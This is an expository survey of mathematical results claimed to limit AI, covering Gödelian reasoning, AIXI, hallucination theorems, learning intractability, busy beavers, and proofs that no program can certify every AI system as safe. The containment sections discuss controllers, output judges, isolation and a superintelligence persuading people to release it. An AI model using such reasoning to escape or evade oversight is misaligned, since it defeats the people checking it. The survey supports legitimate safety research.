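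To follow the person's proof, a reasoner needs to know A's exact code and that A makes no false claims. Reinhardt showed more generally that an idealised truthful machine cannot know both of these things about itself. Alexander constructed one that knows its own code but does not know that it is truthful, in *A machine that knows its own code* (2013).

A truthful machine can know both another machine's code and that the other machine is truthful. Alexander describes an infinite, ranked family of truthful machines in which each machine knows the exact code of every member and knows that all the machines ranked below it are truthful. Each machine therefore has exactly the knowledge about lower-ranked machines that Panigrahy and Sharan attribute to people. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) proves a corresponding result for formal theories.

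A person can also take A's place. Suppose Hannah is an expert who never gives a wrong answer but may decline to answer, and her colleague Omar trusts her. An engineer builds a device that phones Hannah, asks whether the device will ever stop, and waits one minute. The device runs forever if she says "yes" and stops if she says anything else or nothing.

Hannah would be wrong whether she said "yes" or "no", so she declines to answer. Omar can work out in advance that the device will stop. Hannah may understand this as well as he does, and can tell him so after she hangs up, but she can't tell the device. By the theorem's standard, she is not a human-level reasoner. A device containing a telephone is not an ordinary program, so the theorem does not literally cover her, but the same reasoning applies and does not require her mind to be computable. If some program reproduced her answers exactly,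 the theorem would apply directly to that program.

The theorem therefore distinguishes a reasoner from an outsider who trusts it, and either can be a human or a machine. Whether a system counts as "human-level" can depend on whether anyone trusts it. Suppose an accurate system meets the definition while nobody trusts it. If one person starts to trust it, that person can prove that `godel_program` is well-behaved, and the system is no longer human-level, although nothing about it has changed. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* observes that the more people trust an accurate system, the more people can solve an instance that it cannot. If their trust is mistaken, the same short proof may lead them to approve a program that runs forever.

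Panigrahy and Sharan defend their definition by analogy with chess. They argue that if an AI system struggled with positions that most human players could provably solve, it would lack some part of human cognition. But a chess position stays the same whatever the system says about it, so failing to solve it is evidence of a weakness at chess. In contrast, `godel_program` is built to make one particular answer by A false, so A's failure to give that answer is no evidence that A understands programs less well than Omar does.

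### Replies to likely objections

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* discusses three objections, one of which is that the theorem concerns only worst cases. The paper acknowledges that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances, but replies that Gödel's and Turing's results also concerned worst cases and still identified fundamental limits. More speculatively, it suggests that programs which call an AI system about themselves may become less far-fetched as systems become more general. Programs that call AI models are already common, but someone would probably have to deliberately write one that submits its own text to the model and then does the opposite of what the model predicts.

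Another objection is that engineers could extend A, for instance by training a new version A′ to solve the `godel_program` written for A. As with a patched halting predictor, the construction then produces a new program on which A′ must abstain. This gives people no special advantage, because an engineer can build a new telephone device for each trusted expert, and another machine that assumes A′ is accurate can solve the program on which A′ abstains.

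The last objection is that human reasoning also has limits. Panigrahy and Sharan agree that people have limited resources and make mistakes. They claim only that for every accurate, trusted system there are instances that people can solve and the system cannot. People solve these instances by relying on the system never being wrong. A system that makes occasional mistakes is not accurate in this sense, so the main theorem does not limit how capable it can be.

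## Other results said to cap machine intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem applies only to systems that never make a mistake. Other writers have inferred limits on machine intelligence from results about more everyday abilities, namely predicting what comes next, answering questions and learning from examples.

### Ideal prediction and the agent AIXI

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction, Solomonoff induction. Its prior, M(x), is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with the string x when coin tosses determine its program. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so M(x) is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs whose output begins with x. After seeing x, the method predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x). After 010101, for example, it favours 0, because a very short program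 prints the alternating pattern forever.

Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *On the Computability of AIXI* a bound on the errors Solomonoff induction makes when a computable process, possibly with random elements, produces the data. If a predictor that knew the process would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E errors plus a number that grows only like the square root of E. If the process has no random elements, Solomonoff induction makes a finite number of errors in total.

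No program can match this. Given any computable predictor, a short program can generate the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. The predictor is wrong every time, whereas Solomonoff induction would eventually learn the sequence. People are no better off. An opponent who hears a person's guess before choosing each bit can make that person wrong every time, whether or not the person's mind is computable. (Shane Legg later proved that a program able to learn more complex sequences must itself be more complex.)

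Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting. His agent, AIXI, chooses an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a program could simulate, giving simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future.

No computer, however fast, can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter asked how uncomputable it is. They call a quantity limit computable if some program produces a series of answers that eventually settles on the right value, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Halting is limit computable, since a program can simulate another program, output "runs forever" at first, and change its answer if the simulated program stops. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary program can approximate it even with unlimited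 time.

Solomonoff's prior M is limit computable. A program can run all other programs side by side and add each one's weight once its output is seen to begin with x. The total rises towards M(x), though nobody knows how much weight remains to be added. According to Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), the prior's predictions are also limit computable, but a variant of the prior that ignores programs with finite output is not.

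AIXI's status depends on its exact definition:

| Version of the agent | Finding the best action | Finding an action within a fixed margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition, endless future | Not limit computable | Not limit computable |
| Revised definition, endless future | Not computable | Limit computable, but not computable |
| Fixed lifetime | Not computable | Limit computable, but not computable |
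| Known, computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |

The original definition depends on whether the agent's interaction with its environment goes on forever, which is harder to settle than whether a program halts. Leike and Hutter avoid this by defining the value of an action recursively, from the next reward and the value of what follows. Ties cause a separate difficulty, because a program may never establish that two actions are equally good, even as its estimates of their values keep improving. Accepting any action within a small margin of the best removes this difficulty. The negative results for an unknown environment hold for particular choices of universal machine.

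As the last row shows, an agent that knows its environment can compute a nearly optimal action. The limit on near-optimal action comes from not knowing the environment, and people don't know theirs either.

The theorems set no upper limit on the score a computable agent can reach. No computer is fast enough to play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation, yet chess programs beat every human player. Machines can likewise approximate AIXI. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and others built an approximation that learned tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man by playing them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a limit-computable agent whose average shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks towards zero over time.

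### A theorem that language models must hallucinate

Language models sometimes produce fluent false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli set out to prove that no improvement in design or training can eliminate them.

"Hallucination is Inevitable" treats a model as a program that always finishes and returns an output for every prompt. A "formal world" is a function f that gives exactly one correct output for each prompt. Training shows the model examples of prompts with their correct outputs. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, however many examples it has seen, it gives a wrong output for at least one prompt.

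The proof is a diagonal argument. Suppose that a program can list the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. Number the prompts too, and write down what each model outputs for each prompt:

| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **7** | 9 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 7 | **9** | 2 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | **2** |
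| Correct output, f | 5 | 8 | 10 | 3 |

Each correct output is the number on the diagonal plus one, so every model is wrong at least once. Each model makes infinitely many errors if the correct output for each prompt n instead differs from the outputs of models 0 to n. Model 3, for example, is then wrong on prompt 3 and on every later prompt. The argument works for any list of models that a program can generate, and Xu and colleagues note that one such list contains every existing language model.

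A program can compute f by running the listed models and choosing a different output. By the definition above, that program is itself a model. It isn't on the list, and in this world it never hallucinates. The theorem therefore shows that no single model is right in every possible world. Xu and colleagues also conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, arguing that the formal world is part of it. But the proof chooses the correct outputs to contradict the models' outputs, while real facts such as the capital of France don't depend on what a model outputs.

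The table could also have a row for a person. If that person's answers were not computable, a function f would still contradict them, although perhaps no program could compute f.

Xu and colleagues also list specific tasks on which models must fail, most of them because of limits on running time. One is to print every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so a model whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n cannot finish for large n. No person could finish for n = 100 either. Xu and colleagues concede that their main theorem does not apply to models that use databases, search engines or similar tools, because these supply information about f beyond the training examples.

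### Abstaining

The definition of hallucination counts "I don't know" as an error unless it is the correct output. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reply that it is easy to build a model that never hallucinates. The model answers using a calculator and a database of questions with their answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but point out that any model that answers a question outside its training data is wrong in some formal world. The same is true of anyone who generalises from experience, since even a person who expects the sun to rise tomorrow is wrong in some possible world.

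*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) addresses how much such a cautious model could answer. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every arithmetical statement that a standard set of axioms proves and "no" to every one that it refutes, even if the program may give any answer on statements that the axioms leave open. A model that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms prove or refute.

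If the model has no time limit, it can search for a proof and a refutation at the same time. It will eventually answer every question that has one or the other, but it will never answer the rest.

Imamura adds that this trade-off disappears in decidable subjects, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. In that arithmetic, the obstacle is instead computing time, which Xu and colleagues note grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. None of this predicts how often a deployed model will be wrong, as Imamura says.

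*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses a related theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. The theorem applies to a system that always answers and that, if it gets one wording of a question right, also gets every paraphrase right. Such a system must hallucinate infinitely often on certain classes of problem, some of them in basic arithmetic. A system can avoid this by saying "I don't know" on the inputs where it would otherwise hallucinate. The paper does not apply the theorem directly to language models, because it does not claim that current models are consistent across paraphrases in this way.

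### Making errors rare

A model that must make infinitely many errors may still make them very rarely. Suppose half of all the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question longer than 20 words is wrong on infinitely many possible questions, but it gets only about one in a million of the questions people ask wrong.

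Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove two results about language models. First, there is a way to assign acceptable answers to prompts so that every computable model errs on infinitely many of them. Second, for any assignment of acceptable answers and any fixed distribution of prompts, enough training data can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small, provided that the training answers are acceptable and later prompts follow the same distribution as the training prompts. Prompts from an attacker who searches for failures do not meet the last condition.

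The proof uses a deliberately crude model, which memorises the answers to short questions and returns an empty reply to anything else. With enough data, nearly every question that people ask will be one it has memorised. But the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and there are already about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters made from 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method does much better in the worst case without assumptions about how questions and answers are related. Their theorem shows that a model can make infinitely many errors without making them often, but it does not show that a practical model can be reliable. Models that exploit regularities in language need far less data, and how reliable they can become is an empirical question.

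Suzuki and colleagues conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is the cause. One such cause, according to Kalai and colleagues, is that some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They consider hallucination inevitable only at this stage, before the model is trained further to abstain.

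The other cause is scoring that gives no credit for abstaining, so that guessing pays. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini does slightly better if only right answers count, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple remedy on four models from different companies. Each model answered 4,326 questions twice and abstained when it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four then gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the remedy.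 This reduction in hallucination would be hard to explain if the errors came from a diagonal argument.

### Learning human behaviour from examples

The third result would set a much lower limit on machine intelligence. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They infer that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys".

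This claim is about computing time rather than computability. In their formal problem, AI-by-Learning, an engineer has a supply of examples of situations and how a human behaved in each. The engineer must find an algorithm, with a description no longer than K, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. If 3 of 100 possible behaviours are appropriate in each situation, a random choice succeeds 3% of the time. The required margin over chance may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast. With unlimited time, a program could try every description up to length K. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no method is fast enough to be practical.

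Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Take a source of examples, each a string of bits with the label 0 or 1. Either some small, efficient program always predicts the label, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which of these is true is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems.
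3. Suppose that a fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning, and give it these examples.
4. If a perfect small program exists, the method will find a program that beats chance. If not, it will fail, because there is nothing to find.
5. The method would therefore quickly solve a problem that almost certainly has no fast solution.

Guerzhoy objects to step 3. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on every source of examples that an efficient program could generate, but the proof covers only methods that would work on every such source. Researchers have long known that some efficiently computable functions cannot be learned efficiently from examples. A source might, for instance, label each string using a cryptographic function designed to look random, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. Human chess moves, by contrast, follow the rules of chess, and photographs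 have edges, surfaces and objects.

To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so it would equally show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Neural networks have classified them successfully since 2012. That success could be compatible with intractability, which concerns how the required computation grows with problem size and does not rule out success at a particular size. But the same proof would also apply to telling bright images from dark ones, which is easy.

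Van Rooij and colleagues say that their engineer works under highly idealised conditions and that the real task could therefore only be harder. Guerzhoy replies that they simplified the task in some ways but made it harder in another, by allowing the examples to come from any source.

Guerzhoy doubts one possible defence, that people can carry out any algorithm and so human behaviour includes examples as hard as any. Guerzhoy's reason is that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps, though it may be impossible, for an uninteresting reason, if they leave out something essential such as the secret key to a code.

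Guerzhoy does not claim to prove that learning human behaviour is tractable. A correct proof either way would need an exact mathematical description of "human-like" behaviour, which nobody has. It would also need to account for the assumptions built into a learning method, which can make particular kinds of data much easier to learn.

The general theorem applies to human learners too. No child could learn to predict an arbitrary cryptographic function from examples, yet children do acquire human behaviour. If evolution made this feasible by giving them suitable built-in assumptions, engineers can build assumptions into their systems as well.

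### Perfection and capability

Each of the three theorems needs an unrestricted class of tasks, as the comparison below shows.

| Result | What it rules out | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff induction and AIXI | A program that predicts or acts ideally whatever computable environment it is in | Impossible for any program |
| Hallucination theorem | A model that answers every prompt correctly in every possible world | Impossible for any program |
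| Intractability of AI-by-Learning | A fast method that learns from every source of examples that a small program could predict | Too expensive, if a standard conjecture is true |

The first two theorems rule out perfect performance. The third rules out even a small improvement on chance, but only for a method that must succeed on every source. Capability in practice depends only on the tasks a system meets. All three theorems are consistent with a language model that fails at half of its users' questions and with one that outperforms every human expert, so they cannot show that machines must stay closer to the first.

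## The proof that no program can certify every AI system as safe

In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues used undecidability to argue that total containment of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people, is impossible in principle. Their argument combines a correct proof about all programs with an assumption about superintelligent ones that is much easier to dispute.

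### The containment proof

Alfonseca and colleagues describe an AI system as a program R that receives an input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. Containing the system takes two programs:

```
Harm(R, D):
    return TRUE if running R on D harms humans
    return FALSE if it does not

Control(R, D):
    if Harm(R, D) = TRUE then block R
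    else let R run on D
```

`Harm` must always finish and always be right. To show that no such program exists, Alfonseca and colleagues introduce another one, which takes any Turing machine T and any input I for it:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

Here `HarmHumans()` stands for some explicit action that harms people and takes a finite time. The proof then runs as follows.

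1. Suppose that `Harm` exists.
2. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world.
3. If T stops on I, `HaltHarm` reaches its second line and does harm. If T runs forever, `HaltHarm` never gets there.
4. So `Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I))` returns TRUE exactly when T stops on I.
5. Anyone could therefore solve the halting problem by asking `Harm` about `HaltHarm`. No program can solve the halting problem, so `Harm` does not exist.

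This is Rice's theorem for a single property. If a program's actions count as part of its output, "harms humans" is semantic, and it is non-trivial because some programs do harm and others don't. The proof also works for harmless actions. Replacing `HarmHumans()` with a line that prints a poem shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will print that poem.

Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to the property "displays superintelligence", and suggest that people may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. By the same reasoning, no program can decide for every program whether it plays good chess, yet people easily recognise particular programs that do.

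The theorem rules out a controller that blocks every harmful program and lets every harmless one run, but it allows a sound but incomplete controller, which runs a program only if it has a proof that the program is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues say that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. If the controller is sound, all of these errors can be false alarms, in which it blocks a harmless program.

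A controller could also run `HaltHarm` one instruction at a time and stop it just before `HarmHumans()`, without having to know in advance whether T stops. The harmful action is easy to recognise when it comes, so the proof does not show that it is undecidable at runtime whether an action will cause harm, although *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites it as showing this. If an action's harm appears only later, the controller does have to predict it, for example when the action starts another program on a computer that the controller can't reach.

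### From all programs to one superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues add an assumption to extend the proof from programs in general to superintelligence. They set no limit on the complexity of a superintelligence's program R or of the world it acts on. From this they infer that R can imitate a universal Turing machine, and that the possible inputs D include everything one could give to such a machine. R's programming language must also contain `HarmHumans()`.

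With this assumption, R can stay fixed. If R runs whatever program its input describes, no algorithm can decide, for every one of the infinitely many possible inputs, whether R will do harm. Engineers who examine one system at a time may therefore still face an undecidable question about that system's inputs.

But a machine that can run any program doesn't necessarily run every program it is given. If a machine does, and has `HarmHumans()` among its instructions, it will do harm when its input includes that instruction, so we can tell that it is unsafe without using a verifier.

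A machine can run every possible program and still be harmless if those programs have no access to anything dangerous. The containment proof depends on an example of this. T can be any Turing machine, yet Alfonseca and colleagues are sure that it harms nobody, because it is isolated. Similarly, if an interpreter for a Turing-complete language gives programs no way to send data over a network, none of them will send any, even though no algorithm can decide in general which of them will halt. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that complete isolation would make an AI system useless, and that a system that can talk to people may persuade them to release it. These are serious difficulties, but they do not come from computability theory.

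The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was concerned about press reports that presented the paper as proof that complex AI systems must have unintended consequences. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) replies that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have verified much larger programs, including an operating system.

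CSER answers the extra assumption by arguing that engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a system that solves them would choose subroutines likely to finish and to help. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people still choose what to work out, and do so for reasons. It also cautions that complex programs can have unintended consequences and be unpredictable in practice, which it calls a great potential source of risk.

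Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for scheduling trains, but consider it unusable for superintelligent machines because they expect these to be written in Turing-complete languages and to take the state of the world as input. The size and variety of that input are an obstacle, but the language is not, because it determines which programs can be written, not how hard a particular program is to verify. Nearly all the software that engineers have verified is written in Turing-complete languages.

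The term "undecidable" does not apply to a yes-or-no question about one fixed program, such as "Does it do harm on any input?" Such a question may still be impossible to answer in practice, because the engineers' formal system may contain no proof of the answer, or the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find.

### The five-state busy beavers

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard prediction can be with a puzzle that Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before it stops, if it starts on a blank tape. Machines that run forever are excluded. (Alfonseca and colleagues use another version, which counts the symbols left on the tape instead of the steps.) No program can compute S(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any such machine stops by running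 it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop.

In 2021 nobody had proved the value of S(5). Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever but had not been proved to do so, and they thought it reasonable to assume that inspecting a superintelligent machine would be even harder. They also noted, correctly, that it may be possible to determine S(n) for a given n, although the methods needed become more complex as n grows.

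Earlier predictions about these values were too pessimistic. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof of it in 1983. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that S(5) = 47,176,870 still required showing that every other five-state machine either stops no later or never stops, and Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it.

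An online collaboration, bbchallenge.org, determined the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. A five-state machine's rule table has ten entries, each with 20 possible instructions or none, which makes 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, tables. Many of them differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use. To avoid these duplicates, the collaboration started with an almost empty table, ran the machine until it reached a missing rule, and then tried each way of filling it in. This left 181,385,789 machines.

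The collaborators then wrote deciders. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) defines a decider as a program that takes a Turing machine and returns HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Each decider is designed to detect a particular kind of endless behaviour and returns UNKNOWN for the rest.

Most of the deciders in the proof use abstract interpretation. They look for a set of configurations (tape contents, state and position) that includes the starting configuration, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never stops. For example, suppose a machine starts in state A on a blank tape, and whenever it reads a blank in state A, it writes 1, moves right and stays in state A. The machine is then always in state A on a blank, with only blanks to its right. The set of all such configurations meets the three conditions, so the machine runs forever.

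The deciders left 13 machines, each of which needed its own proof. One behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it falls into a repeating pattern, so simulation alone could never have shown whether it halts. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. All 13 were among the machines that Georgi Georgiev had left undecided in 2003 or said he had solved by hand. Alfonseca and colleagues' figure of "about 40" also comes from Georgiev's list.

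In the spring of 2024, an anonymous contributor, mxdys, combined the work into one proof in Coq, a system for writing proofs and checking them by machine. The proof establishes that the deciders are correct, then runs them on all the machines, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq need only check a 121-line file of definitions and the final statement. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating the proof for a second proof checker, Lean, in July 2026, and Marcelo Fornet did most of the translation using Anthropic's Claude.

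Sound deciders that often return no answer, together with 13 individual proofs, were enough to settle every five-state machine without a program that decides halting in general. In one respect, this was harder than verifying a product, because the collaborators had to deal with every machine, however strange, whereas an engineer can abandon a design that is too hard to verify. But a modern AI system is vastly larger than any of these machines.

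### Six states

The six-state case has about 33 billion machines after the same kind of reduction. A further difficulty is that some machines that stop take far too long to simulate. The current record holder runs for more steps than a tower of powers 2^(2^(2^...)) in which the number of twos equals the value of another tower, itself 65,536 twos high.

The other difficulty is that some machines encode hard problems in number theory. In June 2024 contributors singled out a six-state machine now called Antihydra. In effect, it starts with 8 and repeatedly replaces the current number x with 3x/2 if x is even, or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. Antihydra stops if at any point the sequence contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and Blanchard and colleagues put the chance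 that the machine ever stops at less than 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million, but nobody has proved that it never will. The calculation resembles the Collatz problem, a famously difficult question about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers x with 3x + 1.

John Conway proved in 1972 that a general class of such problems is undecidable. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) point out in *At the Limits of Computability* that a particular problem in the class may still have a proof. Their team at Google DeepMind used an AI system to translate eleven more six-state machines into exact arithmetical rules, with proofs in Lean that the translations are correct. It is still unknown whether those machines stop.

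The list of unsettled machines is shrinking quickly, partly because contributors increasingly use AI. With equivalent machines counted once, the list fell from 964 to 797 between 8 and 30 September 2026 (BusyBeaverWiki, *TMBR*, 2026), and to 608 by 30 October (BusyBeaverWiki, *BB(6)*). Antihydra is still on it. Blanchard and colleagues are aware of how earlier predictions turned out, but they predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

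For some larger machines, the usual axioms of mathematics are too weak to prove that they never stop. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in standard set theory and stops if it finds one. If set theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's second theorem set theory cannot prove this. In September 2026 a Twitter user working with GPT-6 Astra reported reducing the number of states to 256. But researchers designed these machines to have this property, and a stronger system can prove that they never stop. If a safety requirement turned out to depend on the consistency of set theory, an engineer could choose another design.

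### Building only from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no program can verify arbitrary AI systems, and conclude that engineers should build safety in from the start (*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, 2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025). They assume a "judge", a program that examines a system's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. Engineers would start with components that provably satisfy the judge and combine them only by operations that provably preserve this property. They could build infinitely many systems this way, all guaranteed to satisfy the judge.

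How useful these systems are depends on which operations preserve the property. Halting is easy to preserve, because if two programs always stop, so does a program that runs one after the other. "Never outputs a number above 100" is harder to preserve, since two programs can both have this property while a program that adds their outputs does not.

Melo and colleagues also want every AI system to reach a final state after finitely many steps, and claim that this makes its other properties decidable. That is true of a feed-forward neural network, which does a fixed amount of computation on an input of fixed length. If the input has n bits, one could run the network on all 2ⁿ possible inputs, although, as they acknowledge, this would take far too long. In general, however, halting is not enough. Let T be any Turing machine, and consider this program:

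```
late(n):
    run T on a blank tape for n steps
    if T has stopped then return 101
    else return 0
```

`late` stops on every input. It returns a number above 100 on some input if and only if T eventually stops, so no program can decide, for every T, whether `late` ever returns such a number. The question becomes decidable if there is a limit on the length of the input, or a single limit on the number of steps for all inputs, because a program can't read more input than it has steps. Melo and colleagues propose a step counter that forces a system to stop. They want it for agents, since a language model that always finishes its answer can still run forever if another program keeps calling it in a loop.

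Another of their proposals has the judge examine each output before it leaves the system, which avoids verifying the model. If the judge rejects an output, the system sends an acceptable default instead. Every output sent then satisfies the judge, provided the model and the judge always finish. The judge's task is much easier than that of `Harm`, which would have to predict everything a program will ever do.

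This guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. Each situation must also have an acceptable default, and stopping abruptly may not be one for a car in fast traffic. A judge that checks outputs one at a time could approve a series of actions that are harmful only in combination.

### A trilemma for verifiers

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier of AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal bases this trilemma on two results, the semantic barrier and the statistical barrier.

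The semantic barrier consists of Rice's theorem, which applies to Turing-complete systems, and the known result that verifying neural networks is NP-hard. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision and are therefore not Turing-complete in the strict sense. For these models, the barrier is the amount of computation that verification requires. Yao (2025) makes a related claim in *The Alignment Trap* about the computation needed to verify sufficiently expressive systems. These are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

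The statistical barrier is supposed to hold however much computing power the verifier has. A verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and a safe system and an unsafe one may agree on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with systems that have one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. Each system takes a number x in the same range and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with θ = 0.04 and a misaligned one with θ = 0.06 differ only when x lies between those two values, so a verifier that tries no such x cannot tell them apart.

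However, Agarwal defines a verifier as receiving the system itself, not just its answers. A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and extremely fast. The proof excludes such a verifier by assuming, at one step, that the verdict depends only on queries. In this example, even a single query, at x = 0.05, gives the right verdict for every θ except exactly 0.05.

The statistical barrier therefore does not apply to a verifier that reads the parameters. Working out a network's behaviour from billions of parameters is harder than working it out from θ, but the obstacle is then the amount of computation required, which is the semantic barrier again. A verifier with a fast method for NP-hard problems could quickly check many requirements of ordinary neural networks from their parameters, contrary to Agarwal's claim that the statistical barrier would remain even with such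 a method. The trilemma still holds because it follows from the semantic barrier alone: if no sound and complete verifier is tractable, no verifier has all three properties.

Agarwal's own experiment uses a verifier that reads parameters. A small network is supposed to output at least 0.5 for every point in a certain square, and the verifier uses the network's weights to calculate a lower bound on its output over a region. Each certificate therefore covers infinitely many points without the verifier testing them individually. The verifier certified regions of up to 49% of the square but could not certify 64% or more. Agarwal presents the failure on the whole square as confirmation that a sound, tractable verifier must be incomplete. But the network's accuracy on a grid of test points was only 95%, so it may violate the requirement somewhere in the square, in which case the verifier was right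 not to certify it.

The statistical barrier applies to an auditor who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies. Agarwal cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. That figure comes from a finite set of test prompts, so it doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to others.

### Finite machines and self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita argues, against Melo and colleagues, that restricting AI systems to finite machines does not remove the undecidability. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and it can represent, for example, the complete run of a program on a computer with limited memory. For any one finite structure, a program can check whether a statement in first-order logic is true by going through the objects. Trakhtenbrot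 proved that no program can list exactly the statements that are true in all finite structures.

A deployed machine with a fixed memory is one finite structure, so the theorem does not show that its safety is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this but notes that the check may require far more computation than is practical. The theorem covers all finite structures because a system that modifies itself might turn into any of them.

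Even a guarantee that covers hardware of every size may still be possible. The theorem rules out a program that gives the right answer for every statement, but "this design is safe on hardware of every size" is one statement, and it may have a proof. Computer scientists have proved, for example, that particular sorting programs work on lists of every length.

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification concerns an operator Φ, a program that takes the text of any AI system and returns the text of its next version. The theorem covers every Φ that meets these conditions:

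- If two systems behave identically, so do their next versions.
- The next version of some safe system is unsafe.
- A system that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and its next version is unsafe too.

For such a Φ, no program can decide, for every system, whether its safety status stays the same in the next version. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

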